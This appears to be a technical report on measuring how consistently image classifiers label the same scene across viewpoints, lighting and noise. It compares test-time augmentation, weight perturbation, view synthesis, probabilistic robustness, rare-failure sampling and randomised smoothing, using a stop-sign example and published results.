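The unstable views were of two main kinds. In an accidental view, the camera's position hides the object's shape, as when a painting seen edge-on looks like a line. The others were mostly views that are rare in training data, such as upside-down objects. Michalkiewicz and colleagues then tested how accurately CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classified each kind.

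| Type of view | Accuracy on household objects | Accuracy on real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 40.2% | 78.6% |
| Rare in training | 22.5% | 68.5% |
| Accidental | 0.8% | 48.4% |

The household categories overlap, which makes the exact label harder to choose. Allowing five guesses raised accuracy on these categories to 68.7% for stable views, but only to 3.0% for accidental ones. The groups contain different objects, so the drop from 78.6% to 48.4% does not measure how often the label changes as someone walks around a single object.

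The sets of accidental views overlapped by 52% on average across the nine models, while the sets of rare views overlapped by only 12%. This suggests that accidental views are hard mainly because of geometry, while the difficulty of rare views depends more on the model. A stop sign photographed edge-on appears as little more than a thin line, so even a better network couldn't recover the word "stop". If the sign is tilted but still readable, one network may misclassify it while another gets it right.

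### Taking the same exposure again

Two photographs of the same scene are rarely identical, even if nothing in it moves. Cidon and colleagues used a phone to take two pictures of a water bottle about a second apart, without touching the phone in between. The pictures looked the same to a person, but an image classifier labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

Part of this variation comes from light itself, which reaches a sensor as separate photons at random times. If a detector expects λ photons on average and records only whether at least one arrived, it registers a hit with probability

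1 − e^(−λ)

If a pixel detects one photon per exposure on average (λ = 1), it has about a 63% chance of detecting at least one in any given exposure, so two identical exposures would differ in whether they detect any light about 47% of the time. The effect is much smaller in good light, where a pixel that detects 10,000 photons on average varies by only about 1% because of random photon arrival.

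In *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference*, Ma, Laydevant and colleagues (2026) worked near the lower extreme. They projected learned patterns of light onto pictures of clothing in ten categories and measured each picture 30 times. Their system averaged 73% accuracy with 4.9 detected photons per decision and 82% with 17. They treat the distribution of labels over repeated trials as the system's confidence. In this report's terms, this distribution is a Wellington Posterior in which only the photon noise varies.

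The 73% doesn't show how consistent the answers were for each picture. The system might have been wrong in 27% of the trials on every picture, or in all 30 trials on 27% of the pictures. Only separate counts for each picture can distinguish these cases.

Camera settings can cause much larger differences. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, whose test set contains 1,000 pictures displayed on a screen and rephotographed under 54 combinations of lighting and manual camera settings. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) added a version with printed pictures, which don't emit light, photographed under 162 combinations that include more kinds of lighting.

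Wei and colleagues ran 44 classifiers on both sets, including recent models trained on images paired with text or on unlabeled images. Under the harshest conditions, average accuracy was below 20%. But exposure differs by a factor of about 160,000 between the darkest and brightest combinations of shutter speed, aperture and sensitivity, so some photographs contain little usable detail. A car's camera normally adjusts its exposure automatically and would avoid most of these settings.

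## Can stability across a scene be estimated from one image?

A car with only one photograph of the sign can't count how often the label would change in other photographs. It has to estimate that number, and the photograph leaves out some of what the number depends on.

Suppose two road junctions produce the same photograph. At the first, a stop sign stands in the open, and the classifier labels 98% of the possible images of the scene "stop sign". At the second, a branch just outside the frame would hide part of the sign from most other camera positions, and the figure is only 70%. A program that receives only the pixels must give the same estimate of this percentage for both junctions. If four out of five scenes that match the photograph resemble the first junction and the rest resemble the second, the average is about 92%, which is too low for the first junction and too high for the second.

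The 92% also depends on how common such branches are, which someone has to learn from other junctions. Tsuei and colleagues call learning from scenes other than the one in the photograph "inductive transfer". Their definition replaces the unknown scene S with S(x), a set of one or more scenes that could have produced the image x. These scenes can be simulated entirely on a computer, as long as nobody can tell their images, including x, from real ones.

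Estimating stability from altered copies of one photograph still requires data from other scenes. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that no calculation on an image can add information about the scene it shows. Tsuei and colleagues apply this to neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that learn one scene from many photographs and can then draw it from any position. The views a NeRF draws contain no more information about the scene than the photographs used to train it. Altered copies can still provide information about the classifier. For example, running it on a slightly shifted copy shows how it responds to that shift, which its output for the original doesn't show.

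### Filling in the missing images

The simplest method is test-time augmentation, in which a program makes altered copies of the photograph and runs the classifier on each. Tsuei and colleagues randomly flipped the picture left to right, shifted it by up to 20% of its size, enlarged or shrank it by up to 20% and rotated it by up to 20 degrees. These changes treat the scene as flat, so the copies never show one object moving in front of another, such as a branch sliding across the sign.

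Depth-based reprojection takes distance into account. A network estimates how far away the surface at each pixel is, and a program then moves an imaginary camera and works out where each pixel would land. When the camera moves sideways, a point shifts across the picture by

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × sideways movement / distance

If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves half a metre sideways, a sign 10 metres away shifts by 50 pixels in the image and a wall 50 metres away shifts by 10. This uncovers a strip of wall up to 40 pixels wide that the sign had hidden. The original image doesn't show that strip, so the program has to fill it in with invented content.

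The new view also depends on accurate distances. For the Objectron videos, Tsuei and colleagues gave the depth network some measured distances for the middle frame, so they regard their result as an upper bound for single-image reconstruction. ImageNetVid-Robust has no such measurements. For many of the images in that dataset, a network trained on driving scenes predicted nearly the same distance everywhere, which made the scene flat again. The team therefore left the method out of the ImageNetVid-Robust comparison.

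Weight perturbation leaves the image alone and relies on the partial equivalence between changing pixels and changing weights. Besides deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, Tsuei and colleagues tried a linearised network, which treats each logit as a straight-line function of the weights near their trained values w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + J (w − w₀)

J lists how much each logit changes per unit change in each weight. If the weights are normally distributed with covariance Σ, the logits are also normally distributed, with covariance J Σ Jᵀ.

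Suppose that "stop sign" leads "give way" by 1.0 on average, and that the lead depends on two independent weights. Its sensitivities to them are 2 and −1, and the weights have variances of 0.04 and 0.09. The variance of the lead is 2² × 0.04 + (−1)² × 0.09 = 0.25, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The lead falls below zero, and the label changes, in about 2.3% of cases. This method doesn't require sampling, but the full calculation is slow, taking about 12 seconds per photograph for ImageNetVid-Robust on Tsuei and colleagues' hardware.

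The weight variances were estimated from 20 linearised networks, each trained without a random 5% of the data. These variances measure how much the weights depend on the training set. The procedure does not involve camera positions or lighting.

Generative networks can draw new images that resemble the photograph. Tsuei and colleagues made some using networks that were trained on cat faces or cars and not adapted to the test pictures. In one example, the network erased a motorcycle, which made the car behind it more prominent. A classifier that changed its label to "car" would have been right, so counting label changes on such images can attribute the generator's error to the classifier. The results were so poor that the team left them out of the main comparison.

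### Averaging the score over altered copies

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, proposed that correct predictions should change less than incorrect ones when an image is altered in harmless ways. They altered each image in five ways, including blurring it and removing its colour, and trained a second network to recognise errors from the classifier's outputs.

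Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, dropped the second network. Their aim was to estimate scene-specific accuracy. The procedure is short:

1. Apply a set of transformations that shouldn't change the label, and keep the original photograph as well.
2. Run the classifier on every version.
3. Take the label predicted for the original and average its softmax value over all the versions.

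With n versions x₁ to xₙ, the estimate is

r(x) = (1/n) × Σ (softmax value of the original's predicted label for xᵢ)

Suppose two photographs both score 0.95 for "stop sign", and the estimate for each is the mean of its own score and the scores of three altered copies. The first photograph's copies score 0.94, 0.96 and 0.95, so its estimate stays at 0.95. The second photograph's copies score 0.90, 0.93 and 0.42, which lowers its estimate to 0.80.

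Measuring accuracy requires the true label, which isn't available, so the softmax value has to be used instead. Its average over the copies is therefore closer to a measure of how consistently the classifier labels them, and it can give them all the same wrong label.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested how well the estimate separates right answers from wrong ones. Their measure is 100 if the estimate ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and 0 if the order is completely reversed.

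| Images | Classifier's accuracy | Original score | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.6% | 69.0 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 (ten kinds of object) | 89.1% | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| ImageNet | 79.3% | 86.2 | 87.3 |

Suppose a system accepts the highest-ranked answers, with at most 1% errors among them, and sends the rest to a person. It could accept 17% of the house numbers using the original score and 56% using the average. On ImageNet, with the same error limit, using the average increased the share accepted by only 1.7 percentage points.

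The transformations had to suit the images. When the only transformation was mirroring, the ranking measure for house numbers fell from 68 to 39, because a mirrored digit is no longer a normal digit, while for CIFAR-100 it barely changed. Mirroring would also suit traffic signs poorly, because it reverses the word "STOP" and turns a left arrow into a right arrow. Bahat and Shakhnarovich chose each set of transformations using labelled images that they kept out of the final test, so the method relies on images of other scenes even though it needs no training.

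The transformations also don't have to resemble real photographs. For house numbers, the chosen set includes shifting 32-by-32-pixel pictures 14 pixels right and 14 pixels up, which pushes about two thirds of each one out of view. Few people would photograph a house number that way. The copies seem to work as a stress test of the classifier, which can reveal fragile answers even if it doesn't show how often they would change in practice.

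Training a classifier on a transformation can make that transformation less useful for such a test. On STL-10, adding one mirrored copy improved the ranking measure by 1.4 points for a classifier that hadn't trained on mirrored pictures, but by only 0.25 points for one that had, presumably because it had already learned to give both versions similar scores. The full set of transformations helped both classifiers.

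### Comparing the estimates with real frames

Tsuei and colleagues used each method to predict the variation across all 20 or so real frames of a video from the middle frame alone. In the table below, the correlations are between predicted and measured scene entropy, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The errors are average differences between predicted and measured percent non-mode, the share of images that don't receive the scene's most common label.

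| Method | Correlation, ImageNetVid-Robust | Correlation, Objectron | Error, ImageNetVid-Robust (points) | Error, Objectron (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time augmentation | 0.60 | 0.56 | 13.0 | 4.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.64 | 11.1 | 2.9 |
| Deep ensembles | 0.61 | 0.66 | 11.8 | 3.1 |
| Linearised network | **0.73** | 0.55 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| Depth-based reprojection | not tested | 0.59 | not tested | 2.8 |
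| Predicting zero for every scene | none | none | 9.3 | 3.2 |

The last row is a simple benchmark. Predicting that no label ever changes gives an average error equal to the average percent non-mode. Only the linearised network did better on ImageNetVid-Robust. Four methods did better on Objectron, but by less than half a percentage point. The correlations are more favourable, so the methods could partly rank scenes by stability, even though they did not accurately predict how unstable each scene was.

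The best result, the linearised network's correlation of 0.68 for percent non-mode on ImageNetVid-Robust, fell to 0.15 on MiniObjectron, the small set of real photographs with more varied camera positions. The network's average error on MiniObjectron was 41 points. On the computer-drawn set, the correlation for scene entropy was 0.23 for test-time augmentation and 0.26 for dropout. That set has only 18 objects, so a correlation below about 0.47 could easily be due to chance.

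Tsuei and colleagues also tried to predict scene entropy directly from the classifier's output for the middle frame. They divided the entropy by its largest possible value to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNetVid-Robust, the entropy of the softmax values had an average error of 0.115, and temperature scaling raised the error to 0.204. Temperature scaling adjusts scores to match how often the classifier is wrong. On those frames, the classifier was wrong about three times as often as its label differed from the scene's most common label, so scores adjusted for errors exaggerate how much the labels vary across the scene.

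Auxiliary networks trained to predict scene entropy from the classifier's outputs fitted their training scenes much better than new ones. The best one reduced the error to 0.059 on ImageNetVid-Robust, but none did better than the unadjusted softmax values on Objectron. Tsuei and colleagues conclude that a single output doesn't contain the necessary information, and that someone has to supply the missing images.

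That conclusion seems too strong. They report correlations of up to about 0.7 for these predictions on ImageNetVid-Robust, close to the linearised network's 0.73, so the output for a single frame contains some information about stability. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found something similar in nine newer models. They could partly separate unstable viewpoints from stable ones using each model's internal summaries. We can thus get some warning from a network that a view is of an unstable kind, even if we can't get a percentage for that scene.

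### Were the methods or the frames at fault?

Tsuei and colleagues describe their attempts to predict the Wellington Posterior as "unsuccessful", and say that the methods, the reference frames or both could be wrong. Twenty frames from a short clip are an unfair sample, and they also give a noisy estimate of each scene's variation, which lowers the correlation even for a good method.

The computer-drawn set has 468 images per object, so sampling noise can't be the main reason its correlations were very low. Tsuei and colleagues take the poor results on their two fairer sets as evidence that the methods are inadequate. This evidence is limited because both sets are small and the drawn images differ from the videos used to train the classifier.

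The methods and the videos also varied different things, a problem that more frames wouldn't fix. The frames of an ImageNetVid-Robust scene span well under a second and look alike, but the augmented copies could be rotated by 20 degrees and shifted by a fifth of the picture. This made overestimation likely, and some must have occurred, since a method that never overestimated couldn't have a larger average error than predicting zero.

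In the Objectron videos, by contrast, people moved the phone through large angles around each object, while the reprojection method moved its imaginary camera by only about 5% of the average distance to the scene. A sideways movement of that size changes the viewing angle by about 3 degrees. Even with perfect depth estimates, the method couldn't have shown the side of a chair that came into view later in the video.

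A fairer test would use the same camera positions and lighting for the estimates as for the reference images. Any remaining difference would come from wrong guesses about the scene. Tsuei and colleagues suggest using a large collection of realistic 3D scenes, or fitting a NeRF to each Objectron video to provide the reference images. They judged that building thousands of detailed scenes by hand would cost too much.

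### Ranking errors without predicting their frequency

Bahat and Shakhnarovich's success is compatible with Tsuei and colleagues' failure because the two teams had different goals. The following invented score ranks four signs perfectly.

| Sign | Estimated agreement | Actual same-scene agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 95% |
| B | 0.97 | 80% |
| C | 0.95 | 60% |
| D | 0.93 | 40% |

A system that can send two of the four signs to a person would correctly choose C and D. But an engineer who read 0.93 as a frequency would expect 7% of the images of sign D to receive a different label, when the true figure is 60%. Bahat and Shakhnarovich note that accepting or rejecting answers depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would leave their results unchanged. Doubling every estimate would also leave a correlation unchanged.

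The same problem arises in 3D scene reconstruction. Klasson, Mereu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in 3D Scene Reconstruction* that uncertainty estimates can rank a reconstruction's errors perfectly and still be far too high or too low. They therefore measure calibration separately.

Test-time augmentation can also make scores match observed frequencies better without improving how they rank scans. Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, altered CT scans in 18 ways, including simulated movement and lower radiation doses, and combined the scores using learned weights. For blood clots in the lungs, one version reduced the expected calibration error from 0.239 to 0.159, but the chance that a scan with a clot scored higher than one without fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.5%. The best version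 reduced the error to 0.109. Taking the highest score from any copy, instead of a weighted average, raised the error to 0.336.

Le and colleagues got the improved frequencies from other patients, by fitting the weights for lung clots on 1,838 labelled scans. The resulting scores describe how often patients with similar scores have the disease, not how often the answer would change if someone scanned the same patient again.

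An engineer could calibrate an estimate of same-scene agreement in a similar way, but would need several photographs of each of many other signs. The engineer might find that, among signs whose first photograph had an estimate of 0.80, other photographs received the same label 88% of the time on average. This would still be a marginal guarantee, because the group could include one sign with 98% agreement and another with 70%.

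### When the copies are the problem

A label can also change because the altered copy is unlike anything in the training data. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) tested four kinds of classifier on three datasets of small medical images, averaging predictions across 50 altered copies of each image. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. Some of the changes were negligible, but one network's accuracy on images of bowel tissue fell from 87.0% to 55.4%.

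Flipping or slightly rotating a tissue sample shouldn't change its diagnosis, so the drop suggests the classifiers handled the altered copies poorly. Medeiros attributes much of the drop to a component that rescales values inside a network using averages recorded during training on unaltered images. The images were also only 28 pixels square, so even a small rotation changes many of their pixels. The drop may be smaller with larger images or with networks trained on altered images.

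The expected calibration error fell from 0.196 to 0.039 in the one combination where accuracy improved, but rose from 0.011 to 0.136 for a network that was already well calibrated on blood cells. If a similar network classified road signs, disagreement between the copies could make a sign's label look unstable even when real photographs of the sign would all receive the same label.

Some newer methods use the copies to change the prediction, which can hide disagreement. For example, test-time prompt tuning adapts a vision-language model to each image using its predictions for altered copies. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) warns that forcing the prediction for the original to match those for the copies can make the model overconfident, particularly when its predictions for the copies are uncertain.

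Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, instead search for the version of a picture that large pretrained models score as most typical, and classify that version. This makes classifiers more robust to rotation and changes in lighting, so it would help with a tilted stop sign. But it relies on the pretrained models' scores, and it reports only one answer, whereas estimating stability requires knowing how much the answers vary across versions of the picture.

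### Do better generators remove the obstacle?

Image generators have improved greatly since Tsuei and colleagues' experiments. Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, distort a photograph slightly, add noise and restore it with a diffusion model (a network that turns noise into pictures), using the original as a guide. In a test where the classifier had one example of each of five new categories, its accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.1% with one generated copy, 69.0% with two and 69.3% with three.

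Bai and colleagues explain the benefit partly with an idealised calculation. If m versions err independently, each with probability ε, the chance that all of them are wrong is ε^m, which is less than 1% when ε = 0.3 and m = 4. But copies of one photograph aren't independent. If mud hides the word on a sign, every copy starts from the same muddy pixels. Bai and colleagues note that adding more noise makes the pictures more varied but can change the type of object.

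View synthesis tries to show a scene from a chosen new position. Tseng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Misaligned Benchmarks for Single-View Novel View Synthesis*, found that earlier tests had underrated some methods by comparing views from slightly different camera positions. Correcting the alignment raised one method's score on a set of property videos from 14.5 to 22.0 decibels, which means its average squared pixel error was less than a fifth of what the earlier score implied. Some generators are therefore better at reproducing visible surfaces than older figures suggest.

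Tseng and colleagues score only the parts of a new view that also appear in the original photograph, because only those parts have a single correct answer. In one collection, they averaged only about 61% of the new view, even after the team chose starting photographs with the most overlap. That count was deliberately cautious, but it still leaves a large area for the generator to fill in with no single correct answer.

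Their own method also shows the limits of invented detail. It built a 3D scene from extra frames produced by a video generator. Using those frames only to choose the initial positions of surfaces raised the average score from 17.6 to 18.4 decibels. Also adjusting the scene to match the frames lowered the average to 17.5, although it helped on one of the test sets. Some generated videos only moved the camera past a flat copy of the photograph, so they had the same limitation as test-time augmentation.

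Checking whether a generated view is faithful is difficult too. Stern, Sobol and Litany (2025), in *Appreciate the View*, altered views either acceptably, by repainting only surfaces that the original photograph didn't show, or unacceptably, by repainting surfaces that it did. A standard measure of similarity to the true view scored the unacceptable views slightly higher on average (18.7 decibels) than the acceptable ones (18.2). The paper's own measure separated the two groups clearly, but it uses the internal calculations of another view generator, so it relies partly on the same kind of learned assumptions.

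Other results suggest that generated views can be useful. *Systematic Evaluation of Novel View Synthesis for Video Place Recognition* (2026) concludes that generated views are compatible with real scene geometry, because adding them to a set of photographs could improve a place recognition system. *MindJourney* (2025) reports that generated views helped a vision-language model answer spatial questions, although some views contradicted a question's premise.

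An estimate of a classifier's stability could depend heavily on which generator the engineer picks, as the success of robot training did in *InfiNoVA* (2026). In tests with the camera in random positions, robots trained without generated views succeeded in 7.5% of attempts. Adding views from one generator left the rate at 7.5%, while adding views from another raised it to 40.5%.

Generators may also be least reliable where the estimate matters most. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that a method for reconstructing objects from one image gave accurate shapes for stable viewpoints but distorted ones for unstable viewpoints. If a car's camera photographs a sign almost edge-on, both the classifier and the program that draws the sign from the front are likely to perform poorly.

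Some methods explicitly use images of other scenes. *UniView* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) retrieves pictures of a similar object and uses them to fill in the parts that the photograph doesn't show. This can produce a convincing back for a chair, but the details come from a different chair. Klasson and colleagues treat unseen parts of a scene as a source of uncertainty that photographs from new positions can reduce. A sharp invented surface can hide that uncertainty unless the generator also produces other plausible surfaces.

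An ideal generator would produce all of those alternatives, each as often as it occurs in the scenes that could produce such a photograph. For the two identical photographs at the start of this section, it would still estimate 92% for both junctions. Its frequencies would also have to be right for the place where the car is driving. A generator trained mostly on well-kept city streets would rarely add the overhanging branch at a country junction, however realistic its pictures looked.

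## How much does the result depend on which conditions are allowed to vary?

Any figure for same-scene agreement depends on which conditions are allowed to vary, even with unlimited photographs of the scene. Suppose an engineer tests one classifier on one stop sign. The classifier might label 99.8% of the photographs "stop sign" if they are slightly shifted copies of a single picture taken at noon, 98% if they cover all viewpoints on dry days, and 50% if they are taken on rainy nights.

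The weight of each condition matters too. This invented table applies three sets of weights to the same sign and the same four rates.

| Condition | Labelled "stop sign" | Weight: daytime commuter | Weight: night-shift driver | Weight: equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 98% | 80% | 10% | 25% |
| Rainy day | 90% | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Dry night | 80% | 8% | 65% | 25% |
| Rainy night | 50% | 2% | 20% | 25% |
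| **All conditions** | | **94.8%** | **76.3%** | **79.5%** |

Each of the three totals is correct for the weights used to calculate it. An engineer who takes the same number of photographs in each condition gets 79.5%, which may not match the total for any driver.

Real conditions also change together. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) reports that a detector's score for finding traffic signs was 0.314 in default conditions, 0.134 in fog, 0.100 at night and 0.057 in rain. Yet the system in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather and only 0.34% in moderate rain. The paper attributes this to cars driving more slowly in rain, which gives the system more frames of each sign. Adding artificial rain to photographs taken at normal speed would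 not reproduce this effect.

The scenes can also change along with the weather. *Beyond Benchmarks* compares four videos, one for each driving condition. Signs appeared in 71% of the frames from dense city traffic but only 13% of those from dark rural roads, so a difference in performance between the two can't be attributed to darkness alone.

### Perturbed pixels and preserved predictions

Much of the research on stability starts from one photograph instead of one scene. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction survives a random change to the photograph. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it as

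PR(x, γ) = P(f(x′) = f(x)), with x′ drawn at random from within a distance γ of x

where x is the photograph, f(x) its predicted label and x′ the altered copy. The engineer has to choose the distribution of x′, which researchers call the input model.

| | Same-scene agreement | Probabilistic robustness |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The scene | One photograph |
| What varies | Viewpoint, light, weather, occlusion, sensor noise | Pixel values, usually within a small distance |
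| Label to match | The scene's most common label | The photograph's label or, in some definitions, the true one |
| What the engineer needs | New images of the scene | The photograph and an input model |

The two quantities are closest when only sensor noise varies. If the car moves half a metre and a branch covers part of the sign, many pixels change by far more than the usual limit. Some methods use rotations and other geometric changes instead of pixel noise, but still start from one photograph.

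The result also depends on which label the copies must match. In the earlier example, the classifier labelled 17 photographs of a sign "stop sign" and 3 "give way". If the engineer makes slightly noisy copies of one of those three, and the classifier labels every copy "give way", probabilistic robustness is 100%, although only 15% of the photographs have that label.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained networks, requires the altered copy to receive the true label. If the classifier labelled the original photograph correctly, this is the same as requiring the label to stay unchanged. If it gave the original and every altered copy the same wrong label, robustness is 0% under the true-label definition and 100% under the unchanged-label one. *PRBench* therefore averages probabilistic robustness only over images that the network originally classified correctly.

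This makes the scores easier to interpret but excludes the original errors from them. The next table compares ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered on purpose to cause mistakes. Both networks have the same design and classify CIFAR-10 pictures, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The noise is uniform, so every change up to the limit is equally likely. The "right before and after" rows multiply accuracy by the share of correct labels kept.

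| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 94.9% | 83.8% |
| Correct labels kept, noise up to 0.03 | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Right before and after, noise up to 0.03 | 92.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct labels kept, noise up to 0.12 | 47.1% | 94.9% |
| Right before and after, noise up to 0.12 | 44.6% | 79.5% |

Adversarial training gives higher probabilistic robustness at both noise levels. But under the weaker noise, the ordinary network is right more often, because it makes fewer errors on images without added noise. An engineer who doesn't know how noisy the camera will be can't tell from these figures which network to install.

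The average also doesn't show differences between pictures. The ordinary network kept 97.6% of its correct labels under the weaker noise, but for about 10% of the pictures it had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 1% of the noisy copies.

A label that stays the same when an image is altered also isn't necessarily a good sign that the label is right. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, altered images in six mild ways, including rotation, blur and compression, and scored how far the label and confidence stayed the same. On unaltered test sets, this consistency score was worse on average at detecting errors than the ordinary softmax score in every family of networks they tried. It added information for some noisy images, but the gain didn't carry over to other kinds of shift. Bahat and Shakhnarovich's results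 were more favourable, but they averaged softmax values over altered copies of each image instead of scoring how much the outputs changed.

### How many samples are enough?

The simplest way to estimate probabilistic robustness is to make randomly altered copies of the image and count how many keep the original label, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. The same statistics apply to new photographs of a scene if the engineer samples the conditions for each one independently from the chosen distribution.

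Suppose none of n samples changes the label. If the true change rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the change rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Samples, all with the same label | 95% upper bound on the change rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

If none of n samples changes the label, the 95% upper confidence bound on the change rate is about 3/n. Twenty identical labels therefore can't rule out a change rate of one in eight. If 3 of the 20 labels differ, the upper bound rises to about 34%.

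Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames, but these don't establish the 1% bound because neighbouring frames are not independent. Taking more samples also doesn't help if they come from the wrong distribution. Thirty thousand photographs taken at noon give a tight bound, but it doesn't apply to photographs taken at midnight.

### Reaching rare failures

Counting becomes expensive when failures are very rare. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use a method called adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. In the stop-sign example, "stop sign" leads the next label by 3.3 logits, and the label changes if random noise reduces the lead to zero. The method could work like this:

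1. Make 10,000 noisy copies of the photograph and record the lead in each.
2. Keep the 1,000 copies with the smallest leads. If these are all at most 2.6, the probability of a lead that small is about one in ten.
3. Duplicate the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Alter each one in many small random steps, rejecting any step that raises the lead above 2.6. The rule for accepting the other steps keeps the copies in line with the original noise distribution.
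4. Repeat with the new copies. If the smallest tenth of their leads are at most 2.0, the probability of reaching 2.0 is about one in a hundred.
5. Stop when the cutoff reaches zero, and multiply the fractions from all the rounds.

If each of six rounds keeps a tenth of the copies, and the label has changed in 30% of the copies in the seventh round, the estimated change rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million.

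Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had checked 500 properties of this network exactly and found that 172 could fail. Plain sampling missed 8 of these even with ten billion samples per property, while splitting found failures for all 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

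If the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the method stops and reports zero. This is a statistical conclusion and doesn't prove that the true value is zero. The small steps may also explore the possible changes poorly, which would bias the estimate. The method requires a way to make any image slightly worse on demand, which is easy with pixel noise and possible in a simulator, but not possible with a camera at a real junction.

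*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposes importance sampling, which draws more samples from regions where failures seem likely and gives each a smaller weight. If a region appears in the sample 100 times as often as it should, each failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. Webb and colleagues avoided this approach because it tends to work poorly when the input has many dimensions, as a photograph does.

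### When nobody knows the distribution

Noise distributions with the same limit can give different results. In *PRBench*, the network with ordinary training kept 47.1% of its correct labels under uniform noise of up to 0.12, but 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.8% under Laplace noise with the same limit. Gaussian and Laplace noise differ from uniform noise in how often each size of change occurs.

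Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, note that earlier methods leave it to the assessor to justify a distribution, which is often infeasible. They instead define a set of allowed distributions and search it for the one that gives the classifier the lowest score. For any distribution in the set, the resulting figure fits into an order:

worst-case robustness ≤ distribution-free robustness ≤ ordinary probabilistic robustness

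To prove this for one photograph, let r(δ) be 1 if the label is correct after a change δ, and 0 otherwise.

- Worst-case robustness is the smallest value of r(δ) over all permitted changes. It is 1 if no permitted change causes an error, and 0 if any does.
- No average of r(δ) can be below its smallest value. This holds for every distribution, so it also holds for the one with the lowest average.
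- The lowest average in the set can't be higher than the average under any particular distribution in the set.

The order stays the same after averaging over many photographs.

Worst-case and distribution-free robustness are equal if the set contains every possible distribution, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the most harmful change. Suppose one permitted change in a million causes an error. Robustness is 99.9999% under uniform sampling but 0% under a distribution with all its probability on the harmful change. The two measures can differ if the set contains only continuous distributions, which assign zero probability to any single change. If the harmful changes are isolated points, distribution-free robustness is then 100%, while worst-case robustness is still 0%. The engineer no longer has to choose one distribution, but the result depends heavily on which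 distributions the set leaves out.

Wang and colleagues searched the set by training a small network to generate noise that shrinks the true label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. The results below are for one CIFAR-10 classifier, given as shares of the pictures it originally classified correctly. In the first four rows, each pixel value can change by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels.

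| Change to the picture | Correct labels kept |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Least favourable noise found | 76.3% |
| Strongest deliberate attack | 0.0% |
| Mild motion blur | 73.7% |

Wang and colleagues call their estimate of 76.3% conservative, but mild motion blur gave a lower figure. Blurring a sharp edge can change a pixel by more than 16 levels, so blur can fall outside the changes their proof allows. The lower figure is therefore consistent with the proof, but 76.3% is not a safe minimum for a camera on a moving car.

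The minimum for the allowed set is lower than this figure. The search that produced it could adapt the noise to both the picture and its true label. A more restricted search, which adapted the noise only to the label, reached 64.9%. A version of that search without the step that enlarges coarse noise patterns to the picture's size reached 36.9%. Wang and colleagues left this version out of their main results because its training was demanding and unstable. A value found by search is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

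Different natural changes can also give very different results. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested a network that correctly classified 90.7% of unaltered images of bowel tissue. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.0% when they changed the colour saturation, 66.0% when they put the images out of focus and 40.2% when they added motion blur. They used the *PRBench* protocol, which counts only images the network classified correctly before they were altered, so these figures should be compared with 100%, not 90.7%. A hospital would need to know how often each problem occurs before it could combine the figures into one number.

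### What does randomised smoothing certify?

Randomised smoothing also adds random noise to a photograph, but its purpose is to give a worst-case guarantee. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) describes the standard version, which comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The engineer runs the original classifier on many copies of the photograph with Gaussian noise and takes the most common label. This procedure is a new, smoothed classifier. Its answer stays the same for every change to the photograph within a radius of

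R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, such as 1.64 for 95%. The guarantee works because two nearby photographs have almost the same range of noisy copies, so the share for each label can't differ much between them.

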